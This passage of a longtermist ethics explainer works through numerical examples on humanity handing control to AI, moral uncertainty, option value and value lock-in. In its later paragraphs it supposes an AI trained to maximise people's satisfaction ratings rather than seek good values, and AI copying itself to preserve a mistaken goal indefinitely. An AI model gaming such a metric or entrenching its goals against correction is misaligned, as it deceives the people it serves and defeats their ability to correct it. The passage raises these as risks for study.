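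For a totalist, this is a catastrophe at either value of α, even if humanity was never going to leave Earth. Dependence matters here, because the skills people lost would have saved them. On the average view, with a billion people alive at a time, 10,000 years adds about as many lives as there have been so far, which brings the overall average to only 60. The loss is just under half of what extinction would remove, so dependence is not quite a catastrophe with α at 0.5. On a person-affecting view, it is far from a catastrophe, since people alive now with 40 years left would have only about a 0.4% chance of seeing the care fail.

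AI might also make humanity safer by preventing wars and pandemics that people could not prevent themselves. *Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes how a choice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from how it changes the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. Suppose a handover to AI would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% but lower the value of a surviving future from 100 to 80.

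- Gain from greater safety: (0.99 − 0.90) × 100 = 9
- Loss from a worse future: 0.99 × (80 − 100) = −19.8
- Overall: −10.8

The handover would be a mistake, even though it reduced existential risk and was not itself an existential catastrophe. If it lowered the value of a surviving future only to 95, it would produce a gain of about 4 and be worth making. People who ask only whether contented dependence is catastrophic could therefore overlook a large loss or reject a beneficial handover.

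### Moral uncertainty and keeping options open

Few people are certain of totalism or of any rival to it. In one example, MacAskill and Moorhouse divide their confidence equally among three moral views and rate a common-sense utopia on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The utopia scores 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value and 0.8 on each of two views with a limit, for an average of 0.53. If the best feasible future had been guaranteed, settling for this utopia would lose 47% of the value, just too little to count as a catastrophe if α is 0.5. Someone who gave half of their confidence to the view with no limit would put the loss at 60%, which would be a catastrophe.

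These averages assume that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is implausible. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this assumption, that discovery should have made people give the view that puts no limit on value less than a billionth of its previous weight, even though a larger universe matters most on that view. The methods MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer give that view more influence, which would make confining humanity to Earth look worse.

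Uncertainty is also a reason to avoid permanent decisions. *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from Ord's book (2020), points out that persecution and intolerance have declined over the centuries, but that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, and that billions of animals suffer in the meat industry. MacAskill adds that when earlier societies kept slaves and subjugated women, it often wasn't obvious that this was wrong, even to the victims. If a generation in 1700 had been able to fix its values forever, it might have done so with a clear conscience, and people now may be making mistakes just as bad.

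We can estimate the value of keeping an option open. Suppose humanity could use its future in two ways, one worth 100 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 50. Waiting reduces the value by 5 but gives people an 80% chance of learning which is better and choosing it. Otherwise they guess. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 85, so keeping the option open is worth 35 more than choosing now.

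That value depends on people's ability to use the option, so a right to change course is worth little to people who no longer habitually ask whether they should. If Ruth's generation had only a 10% chance of working out the answer, waiting would be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 − 5, or 50, which is no better than guessing now.

The AI could do the reflecting for them. MacAskill hopes developers will give AI good, reflective values and not just make it obedient, and a totalist would be satisfied if such an AI found the right answer, even if Ruth did none of the reflecting herself. But an AI trained to keep people's satisfaction ratings high would have no reason to look for that answer. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that AI systems can copy themselves exactly and restore earlier versions to check that their goals haven't changed, so a mistaken goal could last indefinitely.

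*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests guarding against this kind of lock-in by having major international laws and treaties expire unless people renew them. A handover to AI could include the same condition. It would be useful for the first few decades, while Omar's generation could still run a hospital. By Ruth's time, voting against renewal would leave people without medicine, heat and food.
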